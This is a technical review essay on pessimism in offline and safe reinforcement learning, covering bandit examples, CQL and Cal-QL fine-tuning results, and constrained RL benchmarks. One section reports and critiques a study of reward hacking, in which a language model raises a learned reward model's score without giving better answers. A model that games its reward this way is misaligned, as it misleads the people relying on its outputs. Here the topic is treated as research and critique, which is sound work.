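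The neutral agent can gain much more by trying arm B than it can lose. Suppose ten trial pulls are enough to tell which arm is better. If B pays out 1 per cent of the time, the neutral agent averages 0.45 per pull, which is 0.05 less than the cautious agent. If B pays out 99 per cent of the time, the neutral agent averages 0.99, which is 0.49 more. If every payout rate for B is equally likely, the neutral agent averages 0.61 and the cautious agent averages 0.50.

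The advantage of neutrality depends on the agent being able to return to A. An agent that had to choose one arm permanently would expect 0.5 from either, so it would gain nothing from neutrality. The advantage also depends on the data, because if the old policy had pulled the better arm, exploring would only have wasted a few pulls.

### What coverage guarantees

The main theoretical argument for pessimism concerns datasets that do contain good behaviour. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the end of an episode and subtracts the uncertainty $U$ from the estimate at every step. If $U$ is large enough to cover the estimation error, then

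$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $H$ the length of the episode. The average on the right runs over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. Poor data about anything else does no harm.

In a single decision, a pessimistic agent loses at most $2U(a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the best action. To prove this, let $\hat a$ be the action the agent chooses, which is the one with the highest low estimate. The true value of $\hat a$ is at least its low estimate, which is at least the low estimate of $a^*$, which is at most $2U(a^*)$ below the true value of $a^*$. In the warehouse from the first section, the best route was the ramp, with an uncertainty of 20, so the pessimistic robot could lose at most 40. It lost 20. For the neutral robot, the same reasoning gives a bound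 of $U(a^*) + U(\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is now the route that robot chooses. It chose the yard, with an uncertainty of 50, so it could lose at most 20 + 50 = 70. It lost 35.

When the dataset lacks the best behaviour, the guarantee doesn't limit the loss. In the bandit, the uncertainty about B is as large as the whole range of possible rewards, so the bound is at least as large as the greatest possible loss.

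Pessimism isn't the only defensible rule, even in theory. Xiao and colleagues, who found that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules have nearly the same worst-case regret, also proved that no rule can be close to the best possible on every problem. Any rule that does as well as possible in one environment has arbitrarily larger regret than necessary in another. They therefore argue for pessimism using a different standard, which weighs the regret on each problem against the difficulty of predicting, from the data, how much the best action would earn. Under this standard, a rule must have low regret where that prediction is easy but may have high regret where it is hard. Pessimism does well under this standard, but a designer who cares most about datasets that lack good behaviour has no reason to adopt the standard.

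Ni and colleagues add a theoretical case in which a neutral agent outperforms a pessimistic one. They measure coverage by dividing a candidate model's prediction errors on the states a policy would visit by its errors on the dataset. A pessimistic agent has to consider the worst candidate. If one model matches reality on every recorded action but not on some unrecorded action that the policy takes, its error on the dataset is zero and the ratio is infinite. A neutral agent averages the errors over all candidates before dividing, so a model with a probability of one in a million contributes very little. They use this difference to construct a problem in which the neutral policy earns more than the pessimistic one by a provable margin, but they don't show how common such problems are.

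The choice of comparison agent matters here as well. Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, CQL's policy earns at least as much as the behaviour policy, plus a margin of $\alpha d/(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight and $d$ the distance between the two policies used in the previous section. The margin seems to grow with the weight, but a heavier weight also keeps the learned policy closer to the old one. Take again the one-state problem in which the behaviour policy chooses B a tenth of the time and B pays 3 more per step than A, at a discount of 0.99:

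| Penalty weight | Guaranteed gain over the behaviour policy | Actual gain | Gain of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 270 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 270 |

Both agents are safe in the sense that they improve on the default, but the first forgoes 230 units of discounted reward and the second forgoes 266. Kim and Oh's bound on the loss relative to the best policy also has a term proportional to the penalty weight, so a very large weight can loosen the bound.

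### Sorting 33 datasets

To see whether the bandit result holds on harder tasks, Ni and colleagues sorted their 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by data coverage. They then counted how often NEUBAY's average score was the highest or not significantly below the highest.

| Kind of dataset | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
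| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The first group includes records from random policies and from policies that rarely completed their task. The second contains records from several policies of different skill, such as everything an agent did while learning. Most of the third group comes from a single policy that behaved in much the same way each time.

As in the bandit, neutrality does well in the first two rows, where the recorded behaviour leaves room for improvement or the data show enough alternatives to make the world models reliable. The last row is harder to interpret because penalties had mixed effects on narrow data. A penalty almost doubled the score on hopper-medium, but penalties made NEUBAY worse on the five AntMaze datasets (of six) that are also in this group. In AntMaze, the world models have trouble predicting how the robot collides with walls, and the reward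 is so rare that the policy seldom finds it. On two other narrow datasets, NEUBAY remained behind the best methods even with a penalty. Ni and colleagues suggest that the current limits of their world models may be responsible, in which case the poor results on narrow data are weak evidence about neutrality itself.

The best cautious methods still lead on average:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
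|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| AntMaze | 28.9 | 64.9 |

The averages for Adroit and AntMaze are lower here than in the penalty experiment because they include the datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero. NEUBAY beat the best previous score on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On Walker2d with random data, for instance, it raised the best score from 27.9 to 34.1.

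In the penalty experiment, more pessimism mostly lowered a single system's score, yet the systems with the highest averages are pessimistic. These results seem to conflict, but the systems also differ in other ways, including their networks, length of training and use of simulated data.

### Comparisons between published methods

The same difficulty affects comparisons between more and less pessimistic methods. Kim and Oh's modification of CQL, called CPQL, uses up to five recorded rewards in each target. They compared it with CQL and several successors on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets:

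| Method | Total score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 744.1 | 49.6 |
| CQL | 1,010.2 | 67.3 |
| Mildly conservative Q-learning | 1,188.4 | 79.2 |
| Exclusively penalised Q-learning | 1,193.7 | 79.6 |
| CPQL | 1,252.1 | 83.5 |

CQL's three milder successors each score at least 12 points per dataset more than CQL on average. CPQL scores 16 points more, which would be the loss from CQL's excess pessimism if that pessimism explained the whole difference. The gap is largest where the recorded behaviour is mediocre. The six random and medium datasets account for 144 of the 242 points between CQL and CPQL, and the three expert datasets for only 23.

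That pattern fits the coverage argument, but CPQL's longer targets change more than the degree of pessimism. Kim and Oh also tuned CPQL separately for each dataset, choosing from 56 combinations of seven penalty weights and eight values of $\lambda$, which sets how much the longer targets count. The CQL scores in the table come from Lyu and colleagues, who did not tune CQL to match this search.

On three of the 15 datasets, the search selected $\lambda = 0$, which turns off the longer targets and leaves an agent very close to ordinary CQL. Two of these datasets show large gains at a penalty weight of 0.1, compared with typical CQL weights of 5 and 10. The score rose from 47.0 to 66.6 on HalfCheetah-medium and from 7.9 to 31.5 on hopper-random. On the third, HalfCheetah-expert, the selected weight was 3 and the score rose only from 96.3 to 98.0. The lighter penalty is the most likely reason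 for the two large gains, though other software details may have contributed.

The other chosen weights follow the same pattern. The best weight was above 1 on only four datasets, all of which contain expert data. On five of the nine datasets without expert data, it was 0.1, the lowest option. A heavy penalty keeps the agent close to the data, which does little harm when the data are excellent but lowers the agent's score when they are mediocre.

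None of the chosen weights was zero, since the search didn't include it. Kim and Oh tested that case separately by removing the penalty and keeping the longer targets:

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Without penalty | With penalty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.3 | 24.9 | 102.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.7 | 45.3 | 102.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.3 | −0.2 | 85.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.7 | −0.2 | 79.4 |

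Medium-replay data record everything an agent did while training to a medium level of skill. This comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of pessimism, because only the penalty changes. The penalty raises the score by 57 to 85 points. The last row also shows that modest overestimation can ruin a policy. Without the penalty, the average value estimate was only 43 per cent higher (476 against 333), but the robot could not walk.

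A system can therefore perform best with only a little pessimism but far worse with none. NEUBAY's results don't contradict this, because its long simulations already serve much of the purpose of CQL's penalty.

Published scores for CQL itself add another source of confusion:

| Dataset | Original paper, 2020 | CPQL comparison, 2026 | Short run for CPQL comparison | NEUBAY comparison, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
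| HalfCheetah, random | 35.4 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 31.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 53.0 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 62.4 | 75.6 | 70.3 | 95.0 |

The scores differ partly because D4RL's makers reissued the datasets. Kumar and colleagues used the first version of the locomotion data and the later comparisons used a revised one, so the first column isn't comparable with the rest. The other three columns use the same data and still disagree. Kim and Oh copied the scores in the second column, and Ni and colleagues copied those in the fourth, from different earlier papers, whose experimenters had run CQL with their own software and settings. The third column comes from Kim and Oh's own run of 320,000 training steps, about a third of the usual length, yet it beats the copied score on two of the three datasets. Kim and Oh note that CQL is very sensitive to its penalty weight, so such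 differences are unsurprising.

The disagreement is large enough to change conclusions. CPQL scores 95.3 on HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, so it appears to have recovered about 20 points lost to excess pessimism if the baseline is the 75.6 in its own comparison, but almost none if the baseline is the 95.0 in the other paper. Estimates of the loss from pessimism that compare two methods' published scores are therefore uncertain by at least 10 or 20 points on a single dataset, and experiments that vary only the penalty are much better evidence.

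### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also raise a score for a reason mostly unrelated to overestimation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) gave offline agents wrong reward labels, such as zero for every action or the true reward with its sign reversed. On many benchmark datasets, the agents still learned policies that performed well and behaved safely. Online agents are usually very sensitive to such changes, and would have nothing to learn from if every reward were zero.

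The explanation is how a pessimistic agent values leaving the data. Ni and colleagues show that one common form of offline pessimism, which considers only recorded actions when it builds its targets, amounts to assuming that every unrecorded action leads to a trap that gives the lowest possible reward forever. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, the trap is worth −100. With every reward label set to zero, staying within the data is worth 0. The agent therefore has a strong reason to stay within the data even though the labels contain no information about the task. Li and colleagues call this incentive a survival instinct.

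Whether survival leads to a good score depends on how the data was collected. In the hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the only long recordings are of robots that stayed upright and kept hopping. An agent that tries to remain within the data for as long as possible learns to do the same, and staying upright earns much of the true reward. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the dataset, pessimistic learning finds a nearly optimal and safe policy from any reward function in a class, even if that class doesn't include the true reward.

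Some of the points that CQL gains over soft actor-critic on the hopper and Walker2d, where falling ends the episode, may come from the selection of the records, in which case they would appear even with poor reward labels. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so the length of a record there is unrelated to how well the robot ran.

The same incentive hurts performance when the reward labels are right but the records are poor. An agent that behaves much the same under true and reversed rewards is guided mostly by the dataset, so it tends to ignore correct rewards for actions the old policy never tried. In the bandit, a pessimistic agent with accurate labels for arm A still never learns that arm B gives twice the reward.

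## Does the loss disappear once the agent can gather new data?

The agents described so far learned only from a fixed dataset, so they could not find out what their pessimism had made them miss. Many designers instead train an agent offline and then fine-tune it by letting it act and keep learning. Pessimism then loses its main justification. Steier explains that agents that can collect data usually inflate their estimates of uncertain actions so that they try those actions and learn their value.

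When a pessimistic agent starts gathering new data, its performance often collapses before it improves, even though the new data could correct its low estimates.

### How low estimates undo a good policy

Underestimating every option by the same amount doesn't change which one the agent picks, but new data can, because it corrects some estimates before others. If the warehouse robot's estimates for all four routes are 40 too low, it still takes the ramp, which is worth 90 and estimated at 50. During fine-tuning, the robot tries the corridor, earns 60, and raises that estimate from 20 to 60. The corridor now ranks above the ramp, so the robot switches to a route that is 30 points worse.

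A robot with only this choice to make would correct its estimate for the ramp after a single trip. In a task with many steps, the correction takes much longer because the robot calculates the target for each action from its estimate for the next state, which is also too low.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced the collapse to this cause. They trained four offline methods on a task in which a robot arm had to use camera images to pick up one object while ignoring another. All four began fine-tuning with a score of about 50 out of 100. Three then improved slowly. The fourth, CQL, lost most of what it had learned and needed many samples to recover it, which the researchers call unlearning. CQL's value estimates were far below the true returns when fine-tuning began, and its performance recovered while the estimates rose to the right scale.

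### A floor under the estimates

Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning or Cal-QL, changes one line of CQL's code, so that the penalty stops pushing an estimate down once it falls below the value of a reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]$$

Here $V^\mu(s)$ is the reference policy's value in state $s$. Nakamoto and colleagues used the behaviour policy as the reference because they could compute its value directly from the recorded rewards. When $Q(s,a)$ is below $V^\mu(s)$, the maximum equals $V^\mu(s)$, so lowering $Q(s,a)$ further does not benefit training.

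If the warehouse's old controller always took the corridor, the floor is 60. The penalty can then lower the ramp's estimate only to 60, so a trip down the corridor can at most make the two routes' estimates tie. The robot could still switch from the ramp to the side aisle, which is worth 70, for a while. The floor therefore keeps the robot from switching to a policy worse than the reference, but it can still switch to one worse than its current policy.

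The analysis in *Cal-QL* splits the regret in each round of fine-tuning into two parts:

$$V^* - V^{\pi} = \big(V^* - \max_a Q\big) + \big(\max_a Q - V^{\pi}\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $V^\pi$ the value of the current one. The last bracket measures overestimation, which pessimism keeps small. The bracket before it measures how far even the highest estimate lies below the best achievable value, and pessimism makes that larger. Before the robot tries the corridor, the brackets are 40 and −40, and the regret is zero. After the switch they are 30 and 0. A floor close to $V^*$ keeps the first bracket small, which is why the method's guarantee is strongest when the recorded behaviour is good.

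Nakamoto and colleagues tested the change on 11 tasks: four AntMaze datasets, three tasks where a robot arm rearranges a kitchen, three tasks with a robotic hand, and the camera task. Their scores are percentages of the highest possible return. Average regret is the fraction of that return the agent missed over all of fine-tuning, so 1 is the worst result.

| Method | Score before | Score after | Average regret |
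|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL, penalty removed for fine-tuning | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Soft actor-critic from scratch, with the old data | – | 23 | 0.86 |

The two pessimistic agents start with nearly equal scores, so the floor makes little difference to the policy that offline training produces. It matters afterwards, as Cal-QL finishes 19 points higher than the other agent and misses about half as much return along the way.

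A few tasks account for most of that gap. When the robotic hand had to turn a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. This task contributes 86 of the 210 points between the two methods' final totals. Two kitchen tasks and one in which the hand moves a ball contribute another 93. On the two medium mazes, both methods finished at 97 or 98.

Data coverage explains much of the difference between tasks. To test this, Nakamoto and colleagues made a narrow dataset for a medium-sized maze by having a scripted controller walk the robot from one fixed start to one fixed goal. CQL's value estimates were much too low. When fine-tuning corrected them, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. On a diverse dataset for the same maze, the two methods behaved alike, and Cal-QL's floor almost never applied because CQL's estimates were already above the behaviour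 policy's value.

Cal-QL's floor on value estimates doesn't always improve on CQL. Across 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, CQL's average score rose from 66 to 96 during online fine-tuning and Cal-QL's from 60 to 90, with average regrets of 0.12 and 0.17 respectively. Unlearning is thus a serious problem when data are narrow and rewards are rare, but a minor one in locomotion tasks that give a reward at every step.

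### Removing the penalty

Dropping the penalty when fine-tuning started made performance worse, even though the penalty exists to protect an agent that can't collect data. The average score in the table fell from 42 to 29, and the scores on both large mazes and one of the kitchen tasks went to zero. The estimates were still low, and nothing kept the policy from shifting while they changed.

Kim and Oh found that when they switched from CQL to soft actor-critic for fine-tuning, a larger offline penalty weight led to a more severe drop. This is the most direct evidence that pessimism itself causes the unlearning. They trained agents offline for 250,000 steps and then fine-tuned them for 300,000, with five runs for each setting. Their own method, CPQL, which uses several recorded rewards in each target, avoided the drop or recovered from it quickly after they removed its penalty, and its average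 value estimate rose gradually at every weight they tried. Cal-QL also avoided the drop but improved much more slowly.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied a harder case where the agent discards its old dataset before fine-tuning. On one kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell to nearly zero and stayed there. The Cal-QL agent's rate dropped and recovered, but the agent then struggled to exceed its starting level. Zhou and colleagues call a drop "unlearning" if the agent may later reverse it, and "forgetting" if recovery becomes nearly impossible.

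One explanation for the collapse is a downward spiral in the agent's value estimates. The agent's first new experiences lead to states and actions outside the old dataset, where its estimates are especially low. The agent uses those estimates to compute training targets for the new experiences, which lowers the targets too. If the pessimism penalty still applies, it further lowers the estimates for untried actions. By the time the estimates recover, the policy has lost what it learned offline.

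Their solution is a warm-up in which the agent acts for 5,000 steps with its offline policy frozen. It then learns with an ordinary algorithm that has no penalty. Because the early data come from the good offline policy, the agent corrects its estimates for good actions first. Performance still dips at the start but recovers quickly. When Zhou and colleagues kept Cal-QL's penalty after an identical warm-up, learning was much slower. The method also worked on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. The offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and after 18 minutes of fine-tuning, including 11 minutes of warm-up, the arm succeeded in all 20.

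The earlier table, in which CQL failed without its penalty, therefore doesn't show that an agent needs pessimism throughout fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues' agent also used ten value networks and made four updates per step, so the warm-up doesn't explain all of its success, but in three environments the agent's results were worse or much more erratic without the warm-up.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) combined 21 datasets with three offline training methods and ran each of the 63 combinations ten times. In 32 of them, the offline policy was clearly better than the behaviour recorded in the data. In these cases, keeping the offline penalty during fine-tuning reduced the early drop in performance but limited later gains, and a warm-up without the penalty did better in 27 of the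 32. Keeping the penalty did better only where the offline policy was already close to the best possible.

In another 23 combinations, the offline policy was clearly worse than the recorded behaviour. Continuing to train on the old data usually helped in these cases. In 13 of the 23, resetting the agent's networks to random values helped further, which means that offline training had left the agent less able to learn than if it had started from scratch. Pessimism does not explain all of this harm, since one of the three offline methods was plain imitation.

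### Corrections that come slowly

Some recent experiments suggest that online training does not always correct the scale of the value estimates soon enough to be useful. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains only the policy offline and starts fine-tuning with a new value network. On a simulated task with three cubes, it reports that the new network's estimates rose quickly, while those of a network carried over from offline training stayed low and were less accurate throughout. The carried-over estimates may have been low partly because the recorded behaviour was poor. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that putting a lower bound on value updates leaves an agent conservative enough to hinder its improvement, and adds a separate training phase before fine-tuning.

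Underestimation isn't the only cause of the early drop. *OGPO* (2026), which fine-tunes policies for robot control, still describes the drop as pervasive and finds that value estimates swing both above and below the true returns. Its remedy also uses pessimism, by training the policy on a cautious estimate of how much better one action is than another. So an agent may benefit from discarding its old low estimates while staying cautious about new ones.

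How much pessimism is useful also depends on whether the task stays the same. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a range of policies offline, some favouring high predicted return and others low uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy fine-tuned best on the original task. After a change in the simulator's physics and rewards, the most optimistic one did. The paper's full method keeps several of these policies and learns which to use in each state:

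| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| World-model agent trained from scratch | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Pool of optimistic and pessimistic policies | 88.6 | 77.3 |

These are average normalised scores over 12 locomotion datasets after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. Part of the decline on the changed tasks comes from the tasks themselves, since even the agent with no offline training scores 12.5 points lower on them. Cal-QL loses 21.4 points, about 9 more. That extra loss is consistent with pessimism hurting performance, but Cal-QL also differs from the other two in having no world model. Even the pool of policies drops in performance at the start of fine-tuning.

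### More reward hacking after cautious training?

In all these experiments, the agent learned from the true reward during fine-tuning. Developers of language models often have only a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A language model may then raise its predicted reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. A common precaution is to keep the language model close to its starting point during the offline stage.

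Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this precaution can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on pairs of better and worse answers, at three levels of a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its original version. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score from three smaller reward models as the reward. They also measured the true reward, the share of correct answers, but did not use it in training. Their measure of total reward-hacking damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the setting became more conservative.

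The evidence is weak. Three levels can fall in six orders, so a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report a significance level below 0.05, and they give no repeated runs to show how noisy the results are. The more conservative versions also had a heavier penalty during the second stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offline training.

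The damage measure is a bigger problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide the predicted reward and the true reward by their respective starting values, subtract the true result from the predicted one, and add up the difference over time wherever it is positive. But the difference was negative for most of the training, which means that true performance had grown more than predicted reward. The paper interprets it the other way round. In the least conservative run, the difference fell to about −3 million, probably because the model got no answers right in the first batch. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36 per cent would become a normalised score of 3 million. If so, the largest swing in the experiment was an improvement in the least conservative model, and the damage measure counted it as zero.

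The evidence doesn't support the proposed mechanism either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, which makes hacking easier. But the measured variety was almost identical at all three levels of conservatism, and the proof in their appendix implies that variety should increase with conservatism. The reward models did disagree more about the conservative versions' answers (2.09 against 1.80), which may be worth following up. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more levels and other models.

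Even so, their set-up differs from the robot experiments in a way that affects the losses from pessimism. On nine of Nakamoto and colleagues' 11 tasks, plain CQL finished fine-tuning above its starting score, despite its low estimates. The losses from its pessimism were mainly extra samples and poor episodes, and better methods have reduced these losses considerably. The agent could correct its estimates because each action returned the true reward. An agent that receives only a learned reward may not discover that an action it avoids is better than it estimates, however much new data it gathers.

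## How much reward do safe reinforcement learning agents give up?

A safety rule can also reduce an agent's reward by forbidding the best action, even when the agent's value estimates are accurate. Most safe reinforcement learning agents train in a simulator, where they can gather all the data they need. They are usually compared with the same algorithm without the rule.

### The constrained problem

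The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and adds a safety cost for each step and a budget $d$. The agent must solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the policy's expected return and $J_c$ its expected total safety cost. The budget applies to the average, so an agent may overspend in some episodes if it underspends in others. A penalty for side effects works differently, because the designer fixes in advance how much reward each unit of harm is worth.

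Suppose the warehouse robot has three routes, and the budget is two near-collisions per trip:

| Route | Return | Near-collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 90 | 4 |
| Gallery | 80 | 2 |
| Corridor | 60 | 0 |

The Lagrangian method turns this into an ordinary learning problem by putting a price on safety cost. The price is a number $\lambda$, called the multiplier, and the agent maximises

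$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the agent learns from the reward minus $\lambda$ times the safety cost. The algorithm then measures the average safety cost and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while it stays below.

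The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, with a step size of 4. The robot takes the ramp and exceeds the budget by 2, so $\lambda$ rises to 8. The ramp is now worth 90 − 32 = 58, the gallery 80 − 16 = 64 and the corridor 60. The robot switches to the gallery, which exactly meets the budget, so $\lambda$ stays at 8.

With a step size of 6, the multiplier jumps to 12. The gallery is then worth 56, so the robot takes the corridor. Its safety cost is now 2 below the limit, so the multiplier drops back to 0 and the robot returns to the ramp. It alternates between the corridor and the ramp forever. Its average safety cost is 2, which is within the limit, but its average return is 75 instead of 80, and it breaks the limit on every second trip.

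PID-controlled multipliers are meant to dampen such swings. The ordinary update only adds up how far past safety costs exceeded the limit, while a PID controller also responds to the current excess and to how fast the safety cost is changing. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update to policies that are close to the current one and whose predicted safety cost is within the limit, so it doesn't need a running multiplier. A shield blocks dangerous actions before the agent can take them, which requires a model of what is dangerous.

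### Results on HASARD

OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, gave researchers a common set of tasks in which simulated robots pursue goals among hazards. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) notes that simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat more elaborate ones in those early comparisons. Two newer benchmarks report rewards and safety costs for agents with and without a limit on those costs.

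*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) contains six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the screen. In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs a safety cost for overloading itself. In Volcanic Venture it collects items among pools of lava, and in Remedy Rush it collects medicine among poisons. In Collateral Damage it fires rockets at moving targets near bystanders. In Precipice Plunge it must climb down a cave without hard falls, and in Detonator's Dilemma it must shoot explosive barrels without hurting anyone.

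The unconstrained agent uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The constrained agents add a Lagrangian or PID multiplier to PPO. Each cell below gives reward, then safety cost, on the easiest of three levels, averaged over five training runs. The agents settle at safety costs that imply a budget of about 50 for Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge, and about 5 for the others.

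| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | Reward kept by PPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 / 109.3 | 7.5 / 52.4 | 9.0 / 49.8 | 93% |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 / 52.4 | 36.4 / 5.3 | 38.2 / 4.9 | 75% |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.4 / 475.6 | 147.2 / 45.0 | 231.5 / 43.9 | 95% |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 / 172.9 | 42.4 / 52.0 | 45.2 / 50.5 | 88%, just over budget |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 / 41.1 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 55%, just over budget |
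| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 / 14.3 | 21.5 / 5.6 | 26.5 / 5.3 | 89%, just over budget |

The PID agent strictly meets the budget on three tasks, where it keeps 75 to 95 per cent of the unconstrained reward and cuts the safety cost by at least half. On the other three, it exceeds the budget by at most 5 per cent. The plain Lagrangian agent meets the budget only on Precipice Plunge, where it keeps 60 per cent of the unconstrained reward.

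The losses are much larger on the hardest level. While staying within the budget, the PID agent earns 42 per cent of PPO's reward on Collateral Damage and 11 per cent on Precipice Plunge, where the pillars that serve as steps move up and down. On Remedy Rush, the best agent within the budget earns 27 per cent of PPO's reward. On Armament Burden, however, the PID agent earns 40 per cent more than PPO.

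### Results on CRAX

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved robot simulation onto graphics processors. They estimate that their two-week evaluation would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym. The faster simulation let them do ten training runs per result and search over settings.

CRAX has eight tasks, each with a safety cost budget of 25 per episode. A ball-shaped robot drives to goals, pushes a block or circles a point, and an arm reaches for targets. Both have to avoid hazards or boundaries. A six-legged robot walks with some feet off the ground, a two-legged one steps around hazards, and a humanoid moves within a speed limit or under a low ceiling. The table gives reward and safety cost on level 1, the easiest. The last two columns show the best of seven constrained methods that stayed within the budget.

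| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Share kept | Best constrained agent | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6 / 100.4 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 94% | PPO-Lagrangian | 94% |
| Point Push | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 41% | FOCOPS, 64.3 / 24.4 | 100% |
| Point Circle | 127.0 / 45.0 | 89.9 / 25.3 | over budget | CRPO, 114.5 / 24.7 | 90% |
| Reacher Reach | 205.9 / 84.8 | 100.2 / 23.9 | 49% | PPOSauté, 176.6 / 6.2 | 86% |
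| Spider Lift | 16.8 / 59.5 | 15.5 / 9.6 | 92% | P3O, 16.6 / 12.1 | 99% |
| Walker Pathway | 8,262 / 15.0 | 8,974 / 16.6 | 109% | P3O, 9,137 / 16.2 | 111% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 45% | PPO-Lagrangian | 45% |
| Humanoid Height | 5,230 / 20.2 | 2,793 / 6.4 | 53% | PPOSauté, 4,848 / 17.3 | 93% |

FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy. CRPO alternates between steps that raise reward and steps that lower safety cost. PPOSauté includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's observations, and P3O raises a penalty whenever the agent exceeds its budget.

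On seven of the eight tasks, the best constrained agent keeps at least 86 per cent of PPO's reward, but the best agents come from five different methods, so someone who had to pick one method in advance would do worse. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget most reliably across all levels, and on level 1 it kept between 41 and 109 per cent of PPO's reward.

On the harder levels, the shares fall:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, level 2 | Best, level 2 | PPO-Lagrangian, level 3 | Best, level 3 |
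|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 20% | 74% | 12% | 82% |
| Point Circle | 51% | 69% | 42% | 45% |
| Reacher Reach | 33% | 92% | 9% | 61% |
| Spider Lift | 29% | 80% | 0% | 1% |
| Walker Pathway | 65% | 72% | 19% | 39% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 27% | 30% | 33% | 35% |
| Humanoid Height | 48% | 65% | 51% | 71% |

Across these seven tasks, the best constrained agent keeps an average of 89 per cent of the reward on level 1, 69 per cent on level 2 and 48 per cent on level 3. PPO-Lagrangian averages 39 per cent on level 2 and 24 per cent on level 3.

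The table omits Point Goal because its results on the harder levels look inconsistent. Level 2 has more hazards and smaller goals than level 1. As expected, five of the methods, including PPO, score lower on it, but the other three score about twice as high as on level 1. The best constrained agent appears to earn 244 per cent of PPO's reward, but this may only mean that the methods ran on different versions of the task.

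### Tighter budgets

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on HASARD's easiest level with one budget above the default and one below. The agent kept to each budget but earned less reward under stricter ones, and in some tasks the drop was disproportionate to the change in budget. On CRAX, they tried budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

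Moghimi and Ávila Pires give exact figures for Safety-Gymnasium. Their agent takes the budget as an input, so they could train it once and test it at several budgets. It is designed to keep every episode within the budget, not just the average across episodes.

| Task | Return at budget 25 | 15 | 5 | 0 | Kept at budget 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives to goals, level 1 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 26.2 | 79% |
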